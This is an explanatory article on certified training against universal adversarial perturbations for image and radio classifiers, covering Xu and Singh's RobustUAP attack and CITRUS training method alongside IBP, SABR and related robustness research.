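# Gagandeep Singh and Changming Xu on certified training against universal adversarial perturbations

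## Universal perturbations and certified training

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a neural network misclassify it. In an image, a change too faint for a person to notice can make a network label a panda it had recognised as a gibbon. Some defences search for such changes and train the network on the ones they find. Certified training is more ambitious, aiming to produce a network for which a computer program can prove that no change below a stated size will alter the classification.

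Gagandeep Singh and Changming Xu, computer scientists at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, study attacks on neural networks and ways to prove that networks resist them. Singh received a doctorate from ETH Zurich in 2020 and leads a lab that, according to Singh's homepage, tries to build systems "with formal guarantees about their behavior and safety". In *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), Xu and Singh build attacks that still work after a rotation or a change of contrast. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) introduces their training method CITRUS, which is meant to make networks provably resistant to one perturbation reused on many images. Both papers concern which kind of attacker a network should be proved safe against. Most work in the field assumes an attacker who sees each image and designs a separate perturbation for it. Xu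 and Singh think real attackers can seldom do this, and that defending against it lowers accuracy unnecessarily.

### One perturbation per image, or one for all

A classifier scores every class and outputs the one with the highest score. A perturbation v is adversarial for an image x if the network mislabels x + v. The attacker can only use perturbations up to a size ε (epsilon), which in certified training is nearly always the most that any single pixel value may change. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, ε = 8/255 lets each value change by up to 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. The images the attacker can produce form a box around x, with one dimension for every pixel value.

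An attacker computes a per-input perturbation v (Xu and Singh write "single-input") for a specific image x, and computes a new one for the next image. A universal perturbation is one small vector u that, added to many different images, makes the network mislabel a large share of them.

The existence of such vectors came as a surprise. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues found them with a fairly simple algorithm in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016, published at a conference in 2017). It starts from u = 0 and goes through a set of training images one at a time. If the current u already changes the network's label for an image, the algorithm moves on. Otherwise it computes the smallest addition to u that would move the image across a decision boundary, adds it, and trims u back to the size limit. It makes several passes over the set, until u changes the labels of the target share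 of images.

A single vector, computed from 10,000 images and limited to 10 on a pixel scale that runs to about 255, changed the label that a network called VGG-F gave to 93.7% of 50,000 validation images, none of which the algorithm had seen. For ResNet-152, then among the strongest image classifiers, the figure was 84.0%. These figures count changed labels, so they can include images that the network had wrong to begin with. As a defence, the group trained VGG-F for five more passes through the data, adding universal perturbations to about half the images. A fresh perturbation computed against the retrained network still fooled it on 76.2% of the validation images.

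### Why a failed attack proves nothing

Even if that last figure had been 2%, it would not have settled the matter, because an attack is a search and can miss adversarial perturbations that exist. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at a random point in the box, steps in the direction that raises the network's loss (its error score), and clips any step that leaves the box. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten eight for which PGD, with 200 steps and ten random restarts, found no adversarial perturbation of size 0.1. Exhaustive search of the same box found one that the network classified as a two.

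The failure is easy to see in the toy network y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), which *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) uses to explain certified training. Each input can be anywhere in [−1, 1]. ReLU, the most common building block of these networks, returns its argument if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose we use PGD to check whether y always stays above 1, starting from (−0.5, −0.5). The sum there is −1, so the ReLU returns 0 and y is 2. Small changes to the inputs don't change y, so the gradient is zero and the search never moves. The attack fails, even though y equals 0 at (1, 1). Ten random starts would almost certainly include one that finds a violation, because the gradient is nonzero on half the square. In a network with tens of thousands of ReLUs, nobody can say how many starts would be enough.

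A verifier tries to prove that the correct class keeps the highest score at every point of the box. The share of test images for which it succeeds is the network's per-input certified accuracy. The problem is NP-complete, and the running time of exact methods can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Practical verifiers therefore compute a guaranteed lower bound on the correct class's lead over every other class (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*). If the bound is above zero, the proof is complete. If it is below zero, the image is undecided, and the verifier can split the problem into cases according to whether particular ReLUs are on or off, then bound each case until time runs out. Some of the images that fail may be safe, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on the share of images that are safe.

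Training runs into the same difficulty. Ideally one would adjust the weights to reduce, for each training image, the largest loss anywhere in its box, but nobody can compute that largest loss for a network of useful size. Adversarial training substitutes the loss at the point where PGD stopped, which can equal the true maximum but never exceed it. Certified training, in its original form, substitutes a computed ceiling. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, put the relation in one line, which in words reads:

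loss under attack ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ certified loss

Lowering the left-hand quantity may leave the true maximum high at points the search missed, whereas lowering the right-hand quantity far enough forces the true maximum down. Adversarially trained networks often resist attacks well, but verifiers can seldom prove it.

### Bounding the output with boxes

The ceiling is usually computed with interval bound propagation (IBP), which *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) still describes as the basis of most certified training. IBP replaces the single input with a box of possible inputs and computes, layer by layer, the range of each number. In the toy network, both inputs lie in [−1, 1], so their sum lies in [−2, 2]. ReLU turns negative values into 0, which leaves [0, 2]. Subtracting that from 2 puts y in [0, 2]. These three steps prove that y is never negative for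 any input in the square. For a real network, Gowal and colleagues estimate that IBP takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

The answer is exact, since y does reach both 0 and 2. But this toy network suits the method because each input enters the calculation only once. A different network might have a first layer that computes a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂, and a second that adds a and b. Its output is 2x₁, which lies in [−2, 2]. IBP carries forward only the ranges of a and b, both [−2, 2], and drops the fact that x₂ enters them with opposite signs, so it returns [−4, 4], which is twice as wide as the true range.

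Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, give the general rule for networks built only of linear layers. For weight matrices W₁ and W₂, the true half-width of the output is |W₂W₁|ε and the half-width under IBP is |W₂||W₁|ε, where the bars denote the absolute value of each entry. The IBP half-width can be larger because taking absolute values before multiplying prevents terms of opposite sign from cancelling, and the excess builds up with depth. They also work through a small ReLU network in which the wrong class always stays at least 0.3 below the right one. The network is therefore robust, but the IBP bound on the wrong class's lead is 0.6, so the proof fails.

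The loss computed from such a bound can be as high for a robust network with loose boxes as for a fragile one, so training on it pushes the weights toward values that keep boxes tight. Boxes stay tight when weights are small or when their contributions never cancel, and the second condition is a severe restriction. Mao, Müller and colleagues show that for a two-layer linear network with d inputs and d outputs, exact boxes leave a free choice of only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in the combined weight matrix, or 199 of 10,000 when d = 100. Real networks need not reach exactness, but IBP training brings them close to it. They then lose distinctions that depend on one feature counting against another, which lowers their standard accuracy, the share of unperturbed test images they classify correctly. Researchers call this pressure toward simplicity regularisation, and the usual criticism of IBP is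 that it applies too much.

Networks trained with tighter bounds mostly perform worse, contrary to what one would expect. Melis and colleagues, following earlier work by Nikola Jovanović and others, attribute this to the training objective, which tighter bounds make discontinuous and hard to optimise.

### SABR's smaller box

*Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) introduced SABR (Small Adversarial Bounding Regions), which keeps IBP's crude bounds but computes them over a smaller box. For each training image, SABR first uses PGD to search the full box of radius ε for a point with high loss. It then draws a box of radius τ, a fixed fraction of ε, around that point, moving the centre inward if needed to keep the small box inside the large one. IBP runs only on the small box, and the resulting bound becomes the training loss. The method reduces to adversarial training when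 τ = 0 and to ordinary IBP training when τ = ε. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, τ was a twentieth of ε.

Shrinking the box narrows the output intervals more than proportionally. In trained networks, most ReLUs receive negative inputs and return 0. A narrow interval around a negative value stays below zero and becomes 0 at the ReLU, while a wide one can extend above zero, and its positive part passes to the next layer. Müller and colleagues prove that when inputs skew negative in this way, the average output width grows faster than the input width. To test whether smaller boxes also interfere less with accuracy, they compared the direction in which each method's loss pushes the weights with the direction that would improve ordinary classification, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. SABR scored 0.81 and IBP 0.56, each measured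 on a network trained with that method.

With SABR, the training loss is no longer a true upper bound, because it covers only the small box, and the worst case lies outside that box if PGD stopped in the wrong place. In the toy network, with the search stuck at (−0.5, −0.5) and τ = 0.1, the sum lies in [−1.2, −0.8], the ReLU returns 0, and the computed range for y is the single value 2, although the real minimum over the square is 0. Had PGD reached (1, 1), the small box would have run from 0.8 to 1 in each input, and its range for y, [0, 0.4], would have included the true minimum. SABR's loss is therefore an estimate that can be above or below the true maximum.

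A misleadingly low training loss does not invalidate the certificates, because a separate verifier examines the full box around each test image after training. The network is just certified on fewer images. The verifier does have to be good, however. As Müller and colleagues reduced τ, IBP certified fewer and fewer images, while MN-BaB, a verifier that splits the problem into cases, at first certified more. Once the boxes became too small to regularise the network enough, MN-BaB also certified fewer.

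### An attacker who has to commit first

IBP training and SABR both rely on the simplifying assumption that the attacker chooses a perturbation for each image independently. A universal attacker has to choose a single perturbation u before seeing the images.

Per-input certificates remain valid against a universal attacker, since an input that survives every perturbation within ε survives the shared one, but they are pessimistic. For example, suppose a classifier on a single number answers "high" above 0 and "low" below it, with two test inputs, 0.5 (high) and −0.5 (low), and ε = 0.6. A per-input attacker can make both answers wrong by subtracting 0.6 from the first input and adding 0.6 to the second. A universal attacker must apply the same shift to both. Shifting up can cause the low input to be misclassified but moves the high one further from the boundary, and shifting down does the reverse.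 Per-input certified accuracy is therefore 0%, although no universal perturbation within ε can push accuracy below 50%. *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, which introduced the first verifier for this setting, also reports that bounds computed sample by sample are loose because they ignore that the perturbation is shared.

The slack depends on where the inputs are. If both had been high, at 0.5 and 0.4, a single shift of −0.6 would have caused both to be misclassified, and the attacker would have lost nothing by having to use the same shift for both. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured fooling rates that suggest ordinarily trained networks are often closer to this second case. They attribute the effect to correlations between the decision boundaries near different images.

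To use any slack that exists, a verifier or a training method has to follow one u through the network on several images at once. In the per-input problem, each image has its own worst case, and an algorithm can handle them one by one. In the universal problem, it has to bound the average loss under the worst single u, and that maximum can't be split into separate maxima for each image. Xu and Singh describe the universal problem as the harder of the two to optimise, and with CITRUS they try to bound that maximum using boxes like SABR's.

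## Attack experiments and the case for a weaker attacker

An attacker who uses per-input perturbations has to know each input before the network receives it, compute a perturbation for it in time, and combine the two exactly. Xu and Singh call these assumptions unrealistic for many applications. To attack a car's camera, for example, someone would need to read every frame as it left the sensor and change its pixels before the classifier ran, and anyone with that much access to the car's software could do damage in easier ways.

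Xu and Singh instead propose an attacker who does not know the inputs, can only add a signal to them, and cannot control what happens to the signal on the way. One of their examples is a sticker on a camera lens. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a mostly translucent sticker with a small grid of dots that makes a classifier mistake one chosen class of object for another. Their other example is sound sent over the air, such as guitar music that keeps a voice assistant from recognising its wake word. They exclude physical objects built to fool a classifier, because the maker needs access to the original input.

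Attacks become much weaker when the attacker loses control over the signal. A sticker's contrast changes with the weather, and a radio signal shifts in phase and strength as it travels. Xu and Singh tested a universal perturbation from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' algorithm on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It changed 95.5% of a network's labels when they added it exactly as computed. When they first rotated, shifted and stretched it slightly at random, the average fell to 13.6%. High fooling rates for universal perturbations therefore depend on a precise alignment that a sticker would not have.

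### Perturbations that survive a rotation

Xu and Singh's attack, RobustUAP, looks for a universal perturbation u that still works after such changes, by averaging over random transformations τ as well as over images x:

maximise, over all u of size at most ε, the probability that x + τ(u) and x get different labels

A transformation, for example a rotation by 8° followed by a 20% enlargement, changes only the perturbation, not the image. The size of u here is the square root of the summed squares of all pixel changes, not the largest change to any one pixel value.

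Nobody can try every transformation, so the algorithm estimates its success from a random sample. Xu and Singh count a transformed copy of u as successful if it changes the labels of more than a set share of images, 60% in their main experiments. They call the share of copies that succeed the robust success rate. The measured rate lies within ψ of the true one with probability at least 1 − φ if the number of sampled copies n satisfies

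n ≥ ln(2/φ) / (2ψ²)

For ψ = φ = 0.05, the bound is ln 40 / 0.005 ≈ 737.8, so 738 copies are enough for an estimate within five percentage points at 95% confidence, regardless of the size of the network or the image.

This guarantee is much weaker than a verifier's, since it concerns a random transformation and allows for some that defeat the attack. It also assumes that the transformed copies follow a well-defined probability distribution that can be sampled, as uniform random noise does. Xu and Singh's main experiments use rotations, scaling and contrast changes, which they call semantic transformations. They do not claim the guarantee for these, and use the formula there only to choose a sample size.

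### How much of the gain comes from the algorithm

Xu and Singh attacked two pretrained networks, Inception-v3 on ImageNet and VGG16 on CIFAR-10. They computed each perturbation from 2,000 images and tested it on 1,000. The hardest set of transformations for ImageNet combines rotations of up to 10°, shifts of up to two pixels, changes of up to 2% in shear, scale and contrast, and a tiny change in brightness. The table gives robust success rates in per cent. The last column shows RobustUAP limited to the same computing time as gradient descent.

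| Transformations of the perturbation | Standard universal | Gradient descent | RobustUAP | RobustUAP, equal time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, rotation up to 20° | 0.0 | 69.9 | 93.2 | 72.9 |
| ImageNet, shift up to 2 pixels | 35.9 | 96.1 | 97.1 | 96.9 |
| ImageNet, scale, rotation, contrast and brightness | 22.3 | 85.4 | 96.1 | 86.3 |
| ImageNet, hardest set | 0.0 | 63.1 | 86.4 | 72.0 |
| CIFAR-10, same set | 0.0 | 58.3 | 79.6 | not reported |

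Gradient descent in this comparison optimizes the same objective as RobustUAP. The jump from 0% to 63.1% on the hardest ImageNet set therefore comes from including robustness in the objective, and RobustUAP's algorithm adds another 23 points. RobustUAP takes 118 minutes, though, compared with 32 for gradient descent. With equal time, its lead shrinks to 9 points on the hardest set and 3 or less on the others. Gradient descent's rate on the hardest set had a standard deviation of 8.6 points over ten runs, so a 9-point lead is weak evidence that RobustUAP is better.

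Xu and Singh reply that extra time does not help gradient descent. They let it run for 1,250 iterations instead of the usual 250 or so, which took about as long as RobustUAP, and it levelled off near 65%. They add that an attacker computes a universal perturbation once, in advance, and so can wait. This is a good answer if the aim is to judge what a patient attacker could do.

The rates may be less precise than the sampling formula implies. All 28 rates in the main results table match whole multiples of 1/103 after rounding (86.4% is 89 out of 103), which suggests that Xu and Singh measured them on 103 transformed copies, not the 738 they report. With 103 copies, the formula gives a margin of about 13 points. The 23-point lead is still too large to be sampling noise alone.

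An attacker also does not need to know the weather in advance. A perturbation trained on a general mix of colour, spatial and frequency changes had a robust success rate of at least 58.3% under each of 17 kinds of distortion, including fog, frost and JPEG compression. One trained only on fog had a rate of 95.2% under fog but 0.1% under the hardest set above.

The fragility of standard universal perturbations depends on the perturbation moving relative to the image. When Xu and Singh transformed the image and perturbation together, the standard perturbation still changed 75.6% of labels, compared with 91.7% for RobustUAP. Some of those labels would have changed without the perturbation, because the network also makes mistakes on rotated images.

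### A test over the air

All of these image experiments are simulations. Xu and Singh had no hardware for printing high-resolution transparent stickers. Their physical evidence comes from a radio experiment. *Exploring Practical Vulnerabilities of Machine Learning-based Wireless Systems* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which Singh co-authored, reports that experiment in more detail.

The target was FIRE, a neural network that runs at a base station. It uses the signals a phone sends to predict how the station's own signals will change on their way back, so the phone doesn't have to measure and report this. Liu and colleagues rebuilt FIRE in a lab of 10 by 7 metres, with a four-antenna base station and a client device that they moved between 16 positions. The attacker had one antenna and no link to either device. Before the attack, FIRE's predictions had a signal-to-noise ratio of 17.8 decibels.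 Robust universal perturbations lowered it by a median of 4.06 decibels, to about 40% of the original ratio. A standard universal perturbation, which doesn't allow for how the signal changes in the air, lowered it by 1.91 decibels, barely more than the 1.84 from random noise.

Liu and colleagues also tested the attack with parts of it removed. The damage fell most, by 59.5%, when the attacker did not know how its own signal changes on its way to the base station. The attacker learns this by listening to the station's broadcasts and has to recompute the perturbation as conditions change, which took 13 seconds on average on a low-end graphics card. So even this universal attacker observes and computes during the attack. The attacker still cannot obtain the client's signal. In a simulation with a larger power budget, an attacker who knew that signal caused a loss of 10.97 decibels, compared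 with 7.77 for one who did not.

RobustUAP needs the network's gradients, so the attacker has to know the model or have a good substitute. In the radio case, Liu and colleagues trained a substitute of a different design on other data from the same lab, and the attack computed on it was only half a decibel weaker in simulation. Results varied more across image networks. On the hardest set, a perturbation computed for Inception-v3 had a robust success rate of 65.2% on MobileNet, which is also a convolutional network, and 35.1% on a vision transformer, which has a quite different architecture.

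### The pilot defence

Xu and Singh trained a VGG16 network for CIFAR-10 on robust universal perturbations, with a new one for each batch of images, to see whether defending against the weaker attacker reduces accuracy less. The network classified 90.1% of unperturbed images correctly, and the attack's robust success rate was 0.4%. Standard adversarial training, which uses per-input attacks, gave 83.5% and 0.2%. Training took 48 minutes with the standard method and 12 minutes with the new one.

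A 6.6-point gain in accuracy for almost the same protection is attractive, but the measure of protection is lenient. If the 60% threshold from the main experiments applied here, a perturbation that fooled the network on 55% of images under every transformation would have counted as a complete failure of the attack. The result also proves nothing about perturbations the search did not find. CITRUS, their certified method, uses the same idea and checks the outcome with a verifier.

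Liu and colleagues ran a similar trial on FIRE. Under attack, the hardened network had a signal-to-noise ratio of 14.09 decibels, compared with 10.16 for the original. Training time rose from about 5 minutes to 125, so the defence can make training much slower.

Networks hardened against per-input attacks already resist universal ones quite well. Xu and Singh tested RobustUAP on two of the top three entries on RobustBench, a public ranking of hardened networks, and it changed 2.6% and 3.1% of labels on average, compared with 76.4% on the undefended VGG16. They respond that hardened networks are seldom used because they lose too much accuracy. Their case for the weaker attacker therefore rests on this drawback.

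### Attackers outside the simulation

More recent experiments support parts of the realism argument. In *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues (2025) attacked machine-learning programs that manage a mobile network. One program detects jamming and must react within a second. The fastest per-input method took 1.4 or 4 seconds for each input, depending on which copy of the victim's model it used, and would have left 64.5% or 87.5% of inputs unperturbed. A universal perturbation computed beforehand had no such delay, and on a working testbed it kept the program from detecting interference correctly.

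That attack needed a large perturbation, though. With the best substitute model, the program's accuracy was still 98.8% at ε = 0.1 and fell to 37.3% only at ε = 0.5. The time limit also depends on the hardware. The per-input method computes a single gradient, which faster hardware could probably do in well under a second.

In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) attack a camera by scratching its lens or lens cover. They note that a printed sticker, as used in earlier lens attacks, shows in every frame and would be exposed by a routine inspection. When headlights or a bright reflection strike the scratch, a streak appears in the picture. In tests on recorded driving scenes, the streak made depth-estimation networks place vehicles up to 32% too close or 36% too far away. Experiments with real cameras also produced substantial errors. This attacker has to choose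 the attack in advance, just as Xu and Singh assume. But the streak can be visible and changes with the light in the scene, so a proof about one small, fixed perturbation would not cover it.

Evidence on universal attacks against commercial products is limited. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) presents a universal patch that fooled two well-known face-recognition models, but the physical test involved only ten people indoors, and the patch's effect on commercial systems is still unknown. For road signs, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found that known attacks transferred to commercial systems much less often than expected. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reported a 97% success rate against the sign recognition of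 two production car brands, but its attacker makes the sign, a case Xu and Singh set aside.

Attackers can sometimes adapt in real time, too. *From Pixels to Reality* (Leonenkova and Shumitskaya, 2026) demonstrated an attack on a deployed face-recognition camera in which participants hold up a pattern on a smartphone screen and adjust it. They do not need to predict the camera's exact input because they can see whether the attack is working as they adjust the pattern.

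The realism argument does not hold when the attacker supplies the file. Someone who uploads a picture to a content filter knows the input, can work on the perturbation for as long as they like, and controls every pixel. Xu and Singh warn in the CITRUS paper that their threat model could give practitioners "a false sense of security if single-input attacks are feasible".

Per-input attacks may be feasible against one part of a system but not another. The mobile network that Gajjar and colleagues studied also has a program that switches cells off to save power, and such programs typically make decisions minutes or hours apart. A per-input attack on 500 of its inputs took about half an hour and forced the attacker's chosen decision more often than the universal attack did.

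## How the CITRUS training loss is derived

Per-input and universal training differ in the order of two operations. Write L(x + v) for the network's loss on image x after adding a perturbation v. Per-input training looks for weights that minimise

the average over x of (the maximum over v of L(x + v))

while universal training minimises

the maximum over u of (the average over x of L(x + u))

The per-input objective averages the maximum loss for each input (E max, where E is the expectation), while the universal objective maximizes the average loss over a single perturbation shared by all inputs (max E). Both maxima are taken over perturbations within ε. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues presented both objectives together for adversarial training in *Universal Adversarial Training* (2018), six years before CITRUS.

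The universal loss can never be higher than the per-input loss because an attacker who can pick a separate perturbation for every image can also pick the same one every time, as Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018) explain in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*.

The gap between the two losses depends on the inputs. Suppose the perturbation is a single number u, with ε = 1, and there are three inputs. The network mislabels A when u > 0.5, B when u > 0.8, and C when u < −0.6. Each input can be mislabeled under some perturbation, so per-input certified accuracy is 0%. But a shared u cannot be both above 0.8 and below −0.6. The most damaging choice is a u above 0.8, which causes the network to mislabel A and B but not C. If each mistake counts as a loss of 1, E max is 1 and max E is 2/3.

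### Why the shared maximum is harder

E max can be computed with a separate search for each image, but max E can't, because all the images share the same u and the u that maximizes the loss usually differs between images. A perturbation that works on unseen images also has to be computed from a large sample. Mummadi and colleagues therefore thought that computing a new one for every training batch would take too much computation. Shafahi and colleagues avoid this by keeping a single perturbation throughout training and updating it by one gradient step per batch.

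Both groups rely on searches that can miss the worst perturbation, so neither has a guaranteed upper bound on max E. Certified training needs one. Interval bound propagation doesn't give a useful bound here because it bounds each image separately and ignores that the images share one perturbation. For A, B and C, the lowest upper bound it could give is 1, the per-input value.

Xu and Singh avoid this problem by keeping the maximum inside the average, where it can still be computed separately for each image, and taking it over a smaller set of perturbations. This set contains only perturbations that are adversarial for several images, which is how the loss accounts for the same perturbation being applied to every image.

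### k-common perturbations

A perturbation u is k-common if it makes the network mislabel at least k inputs. Let C(k) be the set of all k-common perturbations within ε. Every 3-common perturbation is also 2-common, and every 2-common perturbation is also 1-common, so C(3) lies inside C(2), which lies inside C(1). In the example, C(1) consists of every u below −0.6 or above 0.5, C(2) consists of every u above 0.8, and C(3) is empty.

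Now define E(k) as the average over images of the worst loss that any perturbation in C(k) can cause on that image. Let u* be the perturbation that attains max E, and κ* (kappa star) the number of inputs it fools. Theorem 1 of Xu and Singh is the chain

max E ≤ E(κ*) ≤ E(κ* − 1) ≤ … ≤ E(2) ≤ E(1)

The leftmost inequality holds because u* fools the network on κ* inputs by definition, and so belongs to C(κ*). The loss it causes on any image is therefore at most the worst loss over that set, and averaging over images preserves this bound. The other inequalities hold because the sets are nested, and the maximum over a larger set is at least as large.

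In the example, κ* is 2. Over C(2), the worst loss is 1 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, so E(2) = 2/3, which equals max E. Over C(1), all three inputs have a worst loss of 1, so E(1) = 1. E(1) is essentially the per-input loss, since C(1) includes every perturbation that fools at least one input. The bound at κ* is the tightest in the chain, but it isn't always exact, because different inputs can have their worst losses at different points of C(κ*).

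The chain ends at κ* because C(3) does not contain u*, so a maximum over C(3) gives no upper bound on the loss u* causes.

### Why the authors settle on k = 2

Ideally, CITRUS would train on E(κ*). Finding κ* requires either u*, which the method was meant to avoid computing, or the exact adversarial set of every input (all perturbations within ε that make the network mislabel it) and the overlaps between these sets. Neither is practical to compute for a network of useful size. Xu and Singh use k = 2 instead, because it leads to an efficient algorithm and is the smallest value that ignores perturbations harmful to only one image.

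E(2) is a valid upper bound only if κ* is at least 2. Xu and Singh argue that κ* ≥ 1 is a safe assumption, since even the best certified training leaves some images open to attack. This supports k = 1 but not k = 2. They argue separately that if κ* = 1, there are probably no perturbations that affect several inputs, and training has already succeeded.

The "probably" is needed because u* is the perturbation with the highest average loss, which may not be the one that fools the most images. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, has no upper limit. With two classes, a loss above 0.69 means a wrong label. Suppose one perturbation causes a loss of 10 on one of five images and 0.1 on the other four, for an average of 2.08, while another causes a loss of 1 on all five, for an average of 1. The first is u*, so κ* = 1, but the second fools every image. Shafahi and colleagues warned of this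 effect in universal attacks and capped the loss on each image to prevent it. If the loss counted mistakes, Xu and Singh's reply would be exact, since u* would fool as many images as any perturbation can.

Even if no perturbation fools two images in a batch of five, a universal attacker can still fool one of them, so the guaranteed accuracy for that batch is 80%. E(2) does not train the network to improve on this.

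The effect of setting k = 2 also depends on the batch size. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and almost any perturbation that fools one of them will fool another. Over the whole training set, C(2) would therefore be nearly the same as C(1), and the new loss would be nearly the same as the old one. CITRUS uses batches of five, where a 2-common perturbation has to fool at least 40% of the images, which excludes many more perturbations.

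Working in batches keeps the bound valid in principle, because giving each batch its own worst perturbation can only raise the average loss compared with using one perturbation for the whole training set. Mummadi and colleagues built their defence on this. They divide each batch into small groups, compute one shared perturbation per group, and show that merging two groups never raises the upper bound. Their bounds need no condition on κ*, but in practice they estimate them with attacks and so prove nothing about the trained network. In CITRUS, the condition on κ* applies to each batch separately. With 50,000 images, κ* is almost certainly far above 2, because any image the network gets wrong counts as fooled, whatever the cause. In a batch of five, it can easily be 0 or 1.

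### Using the other images' adversarial sets

Computing C(2) still requires intersecting adversarial sets, so Theorem 2 gives a simpler upper bound. For an image x₀ in a batch, the worst loss over C(2) is at most the worst loss over the union of the adversarial sets of the *other* images.

This has a very short proof. A perturbation in C(2) fools at least two images. At most one of them is x₀, so it fools at least one image other than x₀, and therefore lies in that image's adversarial set. Hence all of C(2) lies inside the union, and the maximum over the union is at least as large. (If C(2) is empty there is nothing to bound.)

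Xu and Singh's proof is longer. They assume that any perturbation that makes the network mislabel x₀ causes at least as much loss as any that does not, and they treat separately the case where no 2-common perturbation makes the network mislabel x₀. The assumption does not hold for cross-entropy with three or more classes. For example, a network that gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and the other two 0.30 each classifies the input correctly with a loss of 0.92. A network that gives the correct class 0.45 and a single wrong class 0.55 misclassifies it with a loss of only 0.80. The direct argument uses neither the assumption nor the separate case, so the theorem holds for any loss.

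Applied to the three inputs, the theorem gives these sets:

| Input | Fails when | Perturbations it trains on | Mistakes there |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | u > 0.5 | u > 0.8 or u < −0.6 | yes, for u > 0.8 |
| B | u > 0.8 | u > 0.5 or u < −0.6 | yes, for u > 0.8 |
| C | u < −0.6 | u > 0.5 | none |

CITRUS penalises the network for its errors on A and B but not on C. A universal attacker does best with a u above 0.8, which fools both A and B, whereas a u below −0.6 fools only C. Per-input training would also push the network to correct C, which might make it lose features that help it classify unperturbed images. Once training has corrected either A or B, no perturbation fools more than one input, and CITRUS no longer penalises the remaining mistakes.

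The example also shows a problem when κ* = 1. If u* fools only C, the loss for A and B can include u*, because u* is in C's adversarial set, but the loss for C cannot. Each image's loss leaves out the perturbations that fool only that image.

### The loss and the training loop

A network's adversarial sets have irregular shapes in thousands of dimensions and cannot be listed during training. Xu and Singh instead use a small box around an attack found by search, an idea they borrow from SABR. Each CITRUS training step processes a batch of n images as follows.

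1. For every image x_j, search for a perturbation v_j that makes the loss on x_j as high as possible. No pixel may change by more than ε − τ, so that a box of radius τ around the result stays within ε.
2. For every pair of different images i and j, add v_j to x_i and draw a box of radius τ around the result.
3. Propagate each box through the network by IBP and compute a loss from the output ranges, using the correct label of x_i.
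4. Add up the losses and adjust the weights to reduce the total.

The loss for image x_i is therefore

L_CITRUS(x_i) = sum over all j ≠ i of L_IBP(x_i + v_j, τ)

L_IBP pits the lowest possible score of the correct class against the highest possible score of every other class:

L_IBP = ln(1 + sum over wrong classes c of exp(upper bound on c − lower bound on the correct class))

Suppose there are two classes, and IBP bounds the correct class's score between 2 and 3 and the wrong class's score between 0 and 1.5. The correct class's score is at least 0.5 higher everywhere in the box, so the loss is ln(1 + e^−0.5), or about 0.47. If the ranges overlapped, the wrong class might score higher, and the loss would exceed 0.69.

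For a batch of five images, CITRUS needs five attacks and 20 boxes. SABR would use only the five boxes that CITRUS leaves out, each centred on an image plus its own attack. Xu and Singh found that including them lowers standard accuracy sharply. They also run the search for 20 steps, compared with SABR's eight.

CITRUS therefore trains on each image with perturbations that the search found for other images. If v_j works only on x_j, the box around x_i + v_j usually gives a small loss and has little influence on the weights. If v_j also works on x_i, the loss is large, and training counters a perturbation that works on more than one image, as a universal perturbation does. IBP still handles one image at a time, so the method avoids joint optimisation.

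Theorem 2 uses a maximum over the other images' perturbations, whereas the algorithm uses a sum. The sum is conservative because L_IBP terms are never negative, so it is at least as large as its largest term. The difference is also small in practice, as Xu and Singh found that on CIFAR-10 one large loss usually accounts for most of the sum.

### Where the proof stops

Both theorems concern complete adversarial sets, while the algorithm uses boxes around one point per image. Nothing proves that those boxes contain the perturbations that matter, and even a perfect search wouldn't guarantee it. Suppose, again with ε = 1, that the network mislabels input D when u is below −0.8 or between 0.5 and 0.6, and input F when u is above 0.8 or between 0.5 and 0.6. The loss is highest at u = −1 for D and at u = 1 for F. With τ = 0.1, a perfect search returns v_D = −0.9 and v_F = 0.9. D then trains on F's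 box, from 0.8 to 1, and F trains on D's box, from −1 to −0.8. The network already labels both inputs correctly in those boxes, and neither box is near u = 0.55, which causes errors on both. The shared search of Mummadi and colleagues is designed to find a perturbation that works across inputs, but CITRUS looks only where an individual image is most vulnerable.

The loss can also be too high, for two reasons. IBP overestimates the range of outputs within each box. The search also returns a v_j even for an image that no perturbation within ε can make the model misclassify, and the algorithm places boxes around that v_j although the image's adversarial set is empty. The loss in the code can therefore be above or below the universal loss it approximates.

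Xu and Singh acknowledge in the CITRUS paper that the boxes only approximate the adversarial regions and that there may be better ways to do so. In *Compression Aware Certified Training* (2025), they describe SABR's boxes as "unsound", meaning that the boxes do not guarantee an upper bound on the loss, but use them again to train networks that stay robust after compression. They justify this by saying that the small boxes improve both standard and certified accuracy.

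De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes the best trade-offs between accuracy and certified robustness to losses that combine attacks with computed bounds. Such losses can be adjusted continuously between the lower bound on the worst-case loss from an attack and the upper bound from IBP. According to *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023), SABR's loss belongs to this family, and the best setting between the two bounds depends on the verifier used to check the trained network.

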